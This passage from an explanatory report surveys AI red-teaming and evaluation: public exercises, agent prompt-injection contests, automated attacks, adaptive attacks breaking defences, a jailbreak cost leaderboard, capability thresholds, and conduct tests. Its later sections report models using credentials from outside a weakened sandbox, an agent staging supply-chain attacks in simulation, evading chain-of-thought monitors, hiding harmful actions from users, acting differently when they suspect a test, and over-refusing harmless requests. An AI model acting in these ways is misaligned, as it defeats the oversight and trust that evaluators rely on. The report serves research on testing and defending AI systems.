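Public exercises can also find problems that a developer's staff would miss because they don't share the users' language or customs. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and a Singapore government agency looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom helped organise these events, report that the results supplied data for new benchmarks.

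Letting more kinds of people test an AI product doesn't give the public much say over it. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found that the public could test only systems that companies had already built, and had no part in shaping those still in development. They still consider the events useful for teaching people how AI systems fail.

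### A report that stayed unpublished

The organisers of the NIST pilot picked testers from its 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. Two teams attacked products from four owners. They had to produce failures in six categories from NIST's framework for generative AI risks, and to judge whether the framework was useful for this kind of testing.

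The teams found 139 new ways past the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays an investigation by WIRED. The targets included Meta's Llama model and a program that generates video avatars. Some systems disclosed personal data, and others gave guidance for cyberattacks. The testers also found some of the framework's categories too vague to apply.

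NIST never published the report. One participant confirms this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short post on a Williams College website, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025. WIRED's sources said that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee added that similar studies had also been very difficult to release under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. The evidence that the report was never published is good, but the explanation comes largely from unnamed sources. Kennedy and colleagues' 2025 paper on the exercise still refers only to an "undisclosed" government partner.

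Company representatives attended, so the owners of the tested products could learn what had gone wrong, but their customers could not. Outsiders can't convert the 139 findings into a success rate because they don't know how many attempts the teams made. They also don't know how serious the failures were or which of them the companies have fixed. NIST did publish a report on the harmless half of the work, the pilot with the meal planner and the spoilers. That report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, covers seven applications from five organisations.

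### Prize competitions

Prize competitions draw far more attempts than the other designs. In March and April 2025, the American security company Gray Swan ran one with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. The targets were AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, databases and payment systems. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, competing for a share of $171,800 in prizes.

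*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition's rules. Each of 44 scenarios specified a forbidden result, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. Software judged the submissions first, and experts at the institute could review its decisions on appeal.

More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total, and every model failed on every kind of forbidden behaviour. The paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7% per user session, which is higher because each session could contain many attempts. Instructions hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7%.

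*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a later contest that dealt only with hidden instructions. An attack succeeded if the agent took a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave no sign of it in its final message to the user. A program checked the action and a model scored the message. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's authors, but here too the participants did not know the models' names.

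The rates of 3.4% and 3.2% can't show whether agents improved, because the second contest used newer models and different scenarios, and made success harder by requiring concealment. Participants could also try an attack, look at the reply and submit it for judging only if it seemed promising. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. The published rates instead divide by all attempts, which counts every unsubmitted one as a failure.

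Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. But the rates are averages over novices and experts, and a skilled attacker can do much better. One family of nearly identical attacks, all from one person, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers also reran some successful attacks against every model. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Someone who starts with one of those attacks therefore has far better odds than the 8.5% average against the weakest model in the contest.

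The count of successful attacks also had a weakness, because many winning attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the contest closed, so the participants had not run out of successful attacks to find.

Prizes shape what people look for. The 2025 contest paid for the number of successes, for speed and for being first, which gave participants a reason to reuse a working attack wherever it fit. Enjoyment can also motivate participants. An article in Forbes' Bosnian edition, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, profiles a 23-year-old security engineer who began because he enjoyed watching models fail. He entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, because it uses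 the contest data to train an automated attacker and a filter that it sells. The company has held further rounds of the hidden-instruction contest, up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection.

### The people who read the results

Software is taking over much of the attacking. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. People still have to read the models' replies. Feffer and colleagues read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results of their simulation. They warn that people who check automated tests are exposed to much the same material as people who write attacks by hand.

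Bullwinkel and colleagues say testers should be free to step away from disturbing material and should have mental health support. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people who curate attack prompts have to decide what counts as harmful without clear guidance or support. These personal accounts and recommendations show that the work can be distressing, but not how many testers suffer lasting effects or how much exposure is too much.

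### Loose definitions and reassurance

Hoda Heidari, who wrote the 2024 critique of "security theater" with Feffer, Sinha and others, complained to policymakers that year about loose definitions of red-teaming. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) records her argument that a government document can call for red-teaming without specifying what it involves, how to do it well or what part it should play in regulation.

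Kennedy and colleagues concede that the field lacks "a coherent theoretical foundation". To remedy this, they propose bringing in members of the public, who have no stake in the product and know the setting in which people will use it. This answers the objection that a company's testers are too close to the company. It does less to fix loose definitions, because a large group given a vague task will interpret it in many different ways. The report on one of the three exercises they present as models never came out.

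People who run competitions give a different answer. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, argues that fixed tests go out of date because attackers keep adapting, and that contests show what determined people can do to current models. In a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan says that good benchmark scores can create a false sense of security. Gray Swan sells security products and CAISI receives the contest data, so both have an interest in promoting contests. But the published contests answer much of the critique, because they state the target, the judge and the number of attempts, and because a result in which every model failed offers little reassurance.

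Singh and colleagues, by contrast, think AI red-teaming has become too narrow. They want testers to examine how a company makes its decisions and the society in which people use its products, as military red teams examine a whole plan. This could uncover causes of failure that no prompt would reveal, but it would make exercises even harder to compare. Contests are easy to compare because they include only failures that a judge can check quickly. Software can verify that an agent deleted a file, for example, but no contest so far has a rule for deciding whether a chatbot has harmed a grieving user over several weeks of conversation.

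## Tests by software: automated attacks

A contest with hundreds of participants takes too much organising to hold for every update, so developers also attack their models with software. The software can run overnight and repeat the same test on the next version.

### The attack loop

Most automated attacks run in a loop. An attacking program, usually a language model, proposes a batch of inputs, and the target answers them. A judge scores each answer by how close it comes to the forbidden result. The program then uses the highest-scoring inputs to write the next batch, until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

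Suppose the appliance shop had run this loop against its assistant before it moved refunds into ordinary code. All 20 messages in the first batch fail, but one gets the assistant to offer to look into a refund. The judge scores that offer above a flat refusal, so the program fills the next batch with variations on that message. If the judge had recorded only success or failure, all 20 messages would have scored the same, and the program would have had no basis for choosing which one to vary.

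Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, group these programs by how they use the score. Some use the target's internal parameters to calculate which change of wording would raise the score. Nasr and colleagues find these programs unreliable, because a small change in a sentence can have a large and unpredictable effect. Others use reinforcement learning to train the attacking model to write better attacks. Search programs leave the attacking model unchanged and ask it to rewrite the best attacks so far.

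Ethan Perez and colleagues described an early version of automated red-teaming in their 2022 paper *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model wrote questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier picked out tens of thousands of offensive replies. Researchers then developed many more attack methods, but tested them on different requests and with different ways of judging the results. HarmBench, published in 2024, gave them a shared list of 510 harmful behaviours and a shared way of judging the results. The HarmBench paper compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and found that no attack or defence was effective every time.

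### Success and variety

A program that is rewarded only for success will repeat itself. Once it has found one way to talk the shop's assistant into a refund, it scores best by sending the same story in slightly different words. The shop then has a thousand recorded failures with a single cause, and fixing that cause doesn't help it find other weaknesses. Perez and colleagues ran into this problem when they used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model. The model could draw offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but its questions became much more alike.

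The usual remedy is to reward novelty as well, for example by deducting points when an attack resembles earlier ones. This lowers the success rate because the program makes some of its attempts in areas where the target may be strong. Even so, a varied set of attacks can be more useful to engineers than a repetitive set with a higher success rate.

### Why fixed lists wear out

A fixed list of attack prompts avoids these problems and gives every model the same test. Free tools make such tests easy to run. For example, garak, an open-source scanner from Nvidia, sends a model many known attacks and checks the replies automatically. Such scans are a good way to check whether an update has brought back an old failure.

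But a list becomes a worse measure of security once developers can train against it. A model may learn to refuse the listed prompts without getting better at refusing anything else. This can happen without cheating, because public prompts can end up in training data and companies block attacks that circulate widely. Scale AI, a data company, used to rank models on 1,000 prompts written by people, but its *Adversarial Robustness* page has marked that ranking as deprecated since January 2025. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they don't end up in training data.

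HarmBench is still in use, but mainly as a source of harmful requests. Researchers now wrap those requests in attacks that they generate afresh for each target. OpenAI goes further and uses self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other, according to the notes to a podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

### Defences that fail when the attack adapts

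Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested with old attack prompts or with general-purpose attack programs given little computing power. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method they thought most likely to work against each defence, adapted it to that defence and gave it plenty of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

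Two of the 12 defences are meant to stop prompt injections by making the user's real task more prominent. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled the judge. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) had already reported that adaptive attacks broke all eight AI-agent defences it examined.

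These results are strong evidence against the original claims, but they don't show that the defences are useless. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own, while a commercial product may combine several. They also ignored the cost of an attack, as cryptographers do, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors offers no real security. A company deciding whether to release a shopping assistant needs to know what an attack costs, and could reasonably disagree with that view, since few thieves would pay for a day on a cluster to steal 100 euros.

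### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tried to measure this cost in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the flagship models of four companies with harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

The team broke down jailbreaks, most of them public, into 67 building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random. One experienced red-teamer then assembled another 500 from the same blocks, choosing combinations that tend to work.

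Trying all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so the team tested in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests in each domain and continued only in domains where the attack succeeded on at least four. Next, the attack had to succeed on half of 24 new requests. The team tried the attacks that passed on the domain's full set of 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 54 of these, or three quarters, counted as a universal jailbreak, even if it worked in only one domain.

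| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,200 |

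The jailbreaks made the models more likely to comply. When the team sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude with none.

The team also tested three older models and found no universal jailbreaks on two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On the third, Grok 4.3, the expert-guided attacks produced ten biological jailbreaks. They produced none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better in the other four domains.

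FAR.AI based a Minimal Standard for Safeguards on its set of attacks. A developer meets it if no known or easily found combination of these attacks reliably gets dangerous help from its model. Timm and colleagues consider this a modest demand, because other companies already use publicly described defences that stop such attacks. They recommend several independent layers, such as filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning, so that one layer can stop an attack that gets past another.

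### What the dollar figures mean

The team calculated the $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so they are average costs, not the cost of finding a first one. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), wrongly says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. In the full results, neither set of attacks produced a universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

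Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of a first jailbreak separately. Their hypothetical attacker draws attacks at random from a kit, tries each on eight requests, and runs a longer check of 103 requests on the promising ones. The cost is roughly the price of one try multiplied by the number of attacks used and the number of tries per attack. They also correct for near-copies, because a random search is more likely to miss ten versions of one trick than ten different tricks.

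On this estimate, a first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found nothing on either model. An attacker who skipped the quick screening would pay $719 to $954 on Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. The cost depends heavily on how the attacker works, but the ranking of the models stayed the same under all the assumptions the team tried.

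The cost of an attack is a useful measure because it reflects how many tries the attack needs, which a success rate alone does not. Developers can also compare it with what an attacker could gain. The industry is starting to rate individual jailbreaks in a similar way. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum that scores each jailbreak partly on how easy it is to find and use.

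The cost of a jailbreak depends partly on what the company charges for using its model, so a company could make its model look more secure by raising its prices. Grok yielded 3.5 times as many random jailbreaks as Gemini, but each jailbreak cost 4.8 times as much on Gemini, because the tests were also more expensive to run there. The figures also leave out the attacker's time and the work of building the kit. Timm and colleagues therefore present them as a way to compare models, not as a market price.

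### Errors in the count

An attack counted as a success only if three automated checks agreed that the reply complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. Team members labelled 600 replies to test this automated judge. It counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

This high miss rate matters because a jailbreak must score 75% to qualify. If the judge missed the same share of successes for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% and barely qualify. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, the same jailbreak would score 67% and fail. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the judge passed ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Still, the counts are probably too low, and the absence of biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence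 of protection than it looks. Some of the protection is clearly real, because the Grok and Gemini services blocked more than 80% of the plain biological requests before the model could answer.

The 600 replies included 200 from earlier Claude and GPT models, but none of those 200 was a successful jailbreak, so the check can't measure how often the judge misses a success on these companies' models. Missed successes are unlikely to explain a gap between zero and several hundred, because the judge would have to miss nearly all of them.

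The team also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that a jailbreak could cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, while more recent work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models, according to The Cognitive Revolution. A universal jailbreak in this test therefore shows that the safeguards failed, but not that the attacker got instructions that work.

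### Why "none found" is a floor

The $14,200 figure for Claude and GPT comes from the rule of three. If 1,000 random attacks include no universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as about three per thousand. Timm and colleagues convert that limit into money and conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This applies only to an attacker who searches the kit at random. Someone with a better method might pay less.

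Adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target, are a better method, but the team left them out because they would have cost too much to run on so many requests. Every attack in the test was complete before the model gave its first answer. The leaderboard is therefore a fixed test of the kind that Nasr and colleagues warn about, although far larger than usual. Passing it is only a minimum standard, so a model that fails has a serious problem.

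Less than a week after FAR.AI published its results, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive and co-wrote the leaderboard. According to the podcast notes, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, while FAR.AI needs only a few hours to break models that anyone can download. A patient attacker could easily spend weeks on the task.

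The leaderboard could also become less informative over time, like any other fixed test. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version so that they could fix the weaknesses, but the companies can now also train against its building blocks. Without new attacks, a better score next year could reflect either stronger safeguards or familiarity with the test. FAR.AI plans to revise the attacks and test each major new model.

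### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused every request would top FAR.AI's leaderboard, because all 360 requests are harmful. Testers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. The shop's burning-smell classifier had this fault when it flagged customers whose toasters burned the bread.

Scale AI's *Fortress* measures both harmful answers and refusals of harmless questions. Experts wrote 1,010 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and terrorism, and crime and financial fraud, each with a harmless counterpart. A panel of AI models grades each answer against criteria written for that prompt. Each tested model gets a risk score for its harmful answers and an over-refusal score for the harmless questions it turned down. A filter that blocks a whole subject lowers the risk score but raises the over-refusal score. Scale AI has published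 500 of the prompts and keeps the rest private, which makes it harder to train for the test.

FAR.AI's data suggest why the second score matters. Anthropic's service blocked all 360 plain requests before Claude Fable 5 could answer. OpenAI's filters let through most of the requests about chemical weapons and explosives, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused them itself. Both approaches stopped the attacks, but a filter that blocks so much is more likely to block harmless questions. Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to an older model. Neither his anecdote nor FAR.AI's test, which included no harmless requests, shows how often this happens.

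How cautious developers can be also depends on the field. According to Gleave, it is practical to refuse a wide range of biology questions, but not cybersecurity questions. Malicious code often resembles ordinary code, and programmers are among the companies' best customers.

### People and software compared

FAR.AI's two sets of attacks allow a limited comparison between an expert and a random search. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's jailbreaks also more often worked in several domains.

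The random search included building blocks that the expert had left out as unpromising, but these added little or nothing. Both approaches found much the same weak spots, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and domain (1 would mean identical rankings). The random search needed few resources and was enough to find where the models were weak, while the expert's attacks showed how weak they were.

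This comparison doesn't show whether the expert or the software is better at inventing attacks, because both used the same building blocks and neither could adjust an attack after seeing a reply. Nasr and colleagues gave people more freedom in an online contest, where more than 500 participants attacked models protected by some of the same defences. The participants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Against the two defences that stress the user's task, participants produced 265 and 178 successful attacks. The search program also beat both defences more than 95% of the time, but its success rate can't be compared with the participants' counts to determine which attacker was stronger.

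Nasr and colleagues conclude that skilled people are still best at tailoring attacks to a particular defence. OpenAI later reported that its automated attacker far outperformed human testers, which suggests that this may be changing. However, OpenAI tested its own attacker, so the result needs independent confirmation.

There is less evidence on price. Nasr and colleagues call large-scale human testing expensive but give no figures, and FAR.AI's dollar amounts leave out the expert's pay. Software isn't always cheap either. One well-known attack program sends the target 512 queries in each of 500 rounds, 256,000 in total, to refine one short piece of text. By comparison, the agent contest of spring 2025 cost less than $3 in prize money per successful attack. However, most of those attacks had to work only once, while a universal jailbreak on FAR.AI's test has to work on 54 of 72 requests.

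## Controlled tests of what a model can do and how it behaves

Contests and automated attacks mostly test safeguards. They don't show how much a model could help someone who got past the safeguards, or what the model does when nobody is attacking it. Testers study these questions in controlled tests, by putting several models through a situation they choose. A capability test measures the most a model can do. A conduct test gives the model a chance to misbehave and records whether it does.

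### How a capability test works

Testers start by removing the safeguards, so that refusals don't affect the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. The testers then work on elicitation, for instance by giving the model good tools, plenty of time and skilled operators.

A score also needs a baseline, and the easiest one to use is an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5 compares the new model with Mythos 5.1, which was three weeks older. It reports only modest differences in biology and chemistry, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below a threshold. However, many modest differences between successive models can add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming.

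Human experts provide a more meaningful baseline, but that baseline depends on which experts the testers recruit. The Decoder describes a biology benchmark on which Claude Mythos Preview solved 82.6% of the problems that a panel of experts could solve and about 30% of those that no one on the panel could solve. Anthropic doesn't know whether 23 of the problems are unsolvable or just extremely hard, and a larger panel might have solved some of them.

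The hardest tasks should be beyond current models, or the test can't measure further progress. The security company Irregular asks models to attack current commercial software and hardware, with a goal that testers can verify and no planted weakness. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model improved substantially at the three lower levels of difficulty, but neither it nor the model it was compared with solved any "Elite" challenge.

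Developers set capability thresholds before testing so that they can't fit them to the results. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Because neither threshold is a score, someone has to judge whether the test results show, for example, that a model could replace an expert.

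Even with a numerical threshold, it can be unclear whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is whether its models have doubled the pace of its progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 100 refits of the calculation, 32 gave a result of 2 or more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

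A developer may also discount a high score. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran a simulated influence campaign and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the targets were simulated people. These objections are reasonable, but the targets were simulated from the start, so a high score should have counted as a warning if a low one would have counted as reassurance.

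### The biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It is the same model as Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos.

Before the release, teams spent 16 hours on biology tasks with help from Mythos 5.2. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare-earth elements. Each scenario had 16 participants. Graders scored the teams' reports on feasibility and other criteria.

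Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated report, but no report to date has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model.

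Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work more than seven times faster. But nobody checked this by doing the work without the model. An uplift trial would measure the difference directly by giving the same task to one group with the model and another without it. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two such trials in biology.

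Mythos 5.2 was good at reviewing literature and computational analysis, but its judgement was poor. It cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. An expert could correct many of these mistakes, so the exercise is better evidence that the model can't replace experts than that it wouldn't help them much.

The teams also had significant trouble with the tools and products they used to access the model. This may have lowered their scores, so the exercise may understate what Mythos 5.2 can do. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but he wants to know what score would have changed the company's mind. Without a stated pass mark, we can't tell from a 3 out of 10 how much margin is left. Mowshowitz also doubts that exercises like this one would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

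### Tests of conduct

In a conduct test, testers leave the model's training unchanged, give it a task with a forbidden shortcut available, and see whether it takes the shortcut. They don't tell it to misbehave, because that would measure ability or obedience. For example, OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors that read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Most of this evidence came from tests that instructed the models to evade the monitors, so it doesn't show that they would do so unprompted.

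Anthropic tested how models behave in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. In most of the more than 1,800 scenarios, a model could complete the task only by escaping, so the right response was usually to leave it unfinished. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Two other recent models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did so in 5.1% and 3.3%.

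With 1,800 scenarios, the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is about four scenarios and could easily be chance. The fall from 21% to 3.1%, or from about 380 scenarios to 56, is very unlikely to be chance. The 3.1% rate doesn't measure how often Mythos 5.2 breaks rules in ordinary work, where sandboxes should be stronger and most tasks have an honest solution. The earlier behaviour also appeared outside this test, when an external tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

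In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people rely on.

OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra, which the company says is less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation that recorded 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, about six per 10,000, and 73 for Sol. But Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

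Both findings can be correct. A model may respect its limits more often across thousands of routine tasks, few of which offer any reason to attack an outsider, and still break them more readily when a task does offer one. The large simulation is more informative for a company that uses Astra for routine office work, while AISI's result is more relevant to one that gives it security work.

AISI ran its test entirely in simulation, which avoids the danger of AI agents attacking real targets. Some agents did so in earlier cyber evaluations, in which AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled the developers' classifiers. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the reported incidents. Simon Willison, a software developer, finds the incidents unsurprising given the set-up, but was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. In October 2026, AISI published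 an account of security changes it had made to its evaluations.

### Automated audits

People would take too long to write and read thousands of scenarios for every new model, so in an automated audit, one model stages the scenarios for another. Anthropic released a free tool for this, Petri, in 2025. To test the appliance shop's assistant, someone might give Petri a short instruction to check whether the assistant would hide a refund it had paid by mistake.

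An auditor model turns the instruction into a scenario. It plays the customer and the shop's manager, and when the assistant looks up an order, the auditor invents the record. It can adapt to each reply or go back to an earlier point and take the conversation in another direction. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception or helping with misuse.

Anthropic uses an automated audit to compare each new model with earlier ones. It found slightly more misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5. Compared with Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 cooperated somewhat more readily with misuse and with people who claimed authority they couldn't prove. But it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task, so a single overall score would hide changes in both directions.

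A good average score can also hide a serious weakness, so it is weak evidence about any particular kind of misconduct. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Yet the same model reached outside the weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The two results are compatible because the audit covers a broad range of behaviour, while the sandbox test concentrates on one kind of misconduct.

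An auditor that has to invent a whole company's records for a staged scene is likely to get some details wrong, and the model under test may detect the errors.

### How testers detect suspicion

Evaluation awareness is easiest to detect when a model writes in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

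Counts of a model's comments about being tested can mislead. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of them than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a page in an online guide to that model's card, Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them. The model's reasoning about tests had changed less. A model can also suspect a test without writing anything about it. According to *Section 4a* of the same guide, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the audit transcripts.

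Researchers look for a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces a reply. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method behind Anthropic's latest figures. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signals connect the suspicion to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 received such a score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview isn't comparable, because it is the share of transcripts in which the model merely considered the possibility that it was being tested.

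On a plain reading, suspicion affected what Mythos 5.2 did in more than 40% of its audit. But as cheema complains, Anthropic's card gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The card's wording is also unclear about how common the suspicion was.

Developers can't easily train away a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes a project that removed every example of this awareness from the early training material. The awareness still increased, even though the training run was very short. The speaker expects the same to happen to anyone who trains modern models by reinforcement learning.

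### Does suspicion change the scores?

Researchers can check whether suspicion of being tested affects a model's behaviour by weakening the internal signals linked to that suspicion while the model runs, then repeating the test. When researchers did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often, so its original score had probably been too good. In another model, the same treatment reduced comments about tests but hardly changed the rate of misbehaviour. That model may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, but the treatment did not remove all its suspicion, so the experiment can't rule out that the remaining suspicion affected its behaviour. Altering a model's internal signals can also disturb unrelated behaviour, so researchers need a control, such as a random change of the same size.

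Another way is to make the test more realistic. If misconduct rises as scenarios become harder to tell from real use, the earlier scores made the model look better behaved than it is. Igor Ivanov claims to have built scenarios that models can't distinguish from real user data. He thinks it doesn't matter if a model constantly expects tests, as long as it can't tell them from real use. This is a sensible goal, because such a model would have no basis for behaving differently when tested. But realism is hardest to achieve in tests for serious harm, where it matters most. Replayed user conversations are realistic but contain few chances to do serious harm, while a scenario built to offer one, such as by leaving a password unguarded, looks like a test.

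A model can therefore seem to improve either because training has improved its conduct or because it has become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but the model also commented significantly more often than earlier models on being tested, so either explanation could apply. The sandbox results for Mythos 5.2 raise the same problem, because it misbehaved far less than Mythos 5.1 but was also more suspicious.

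For the sandbox, the published figures favour real improvement:

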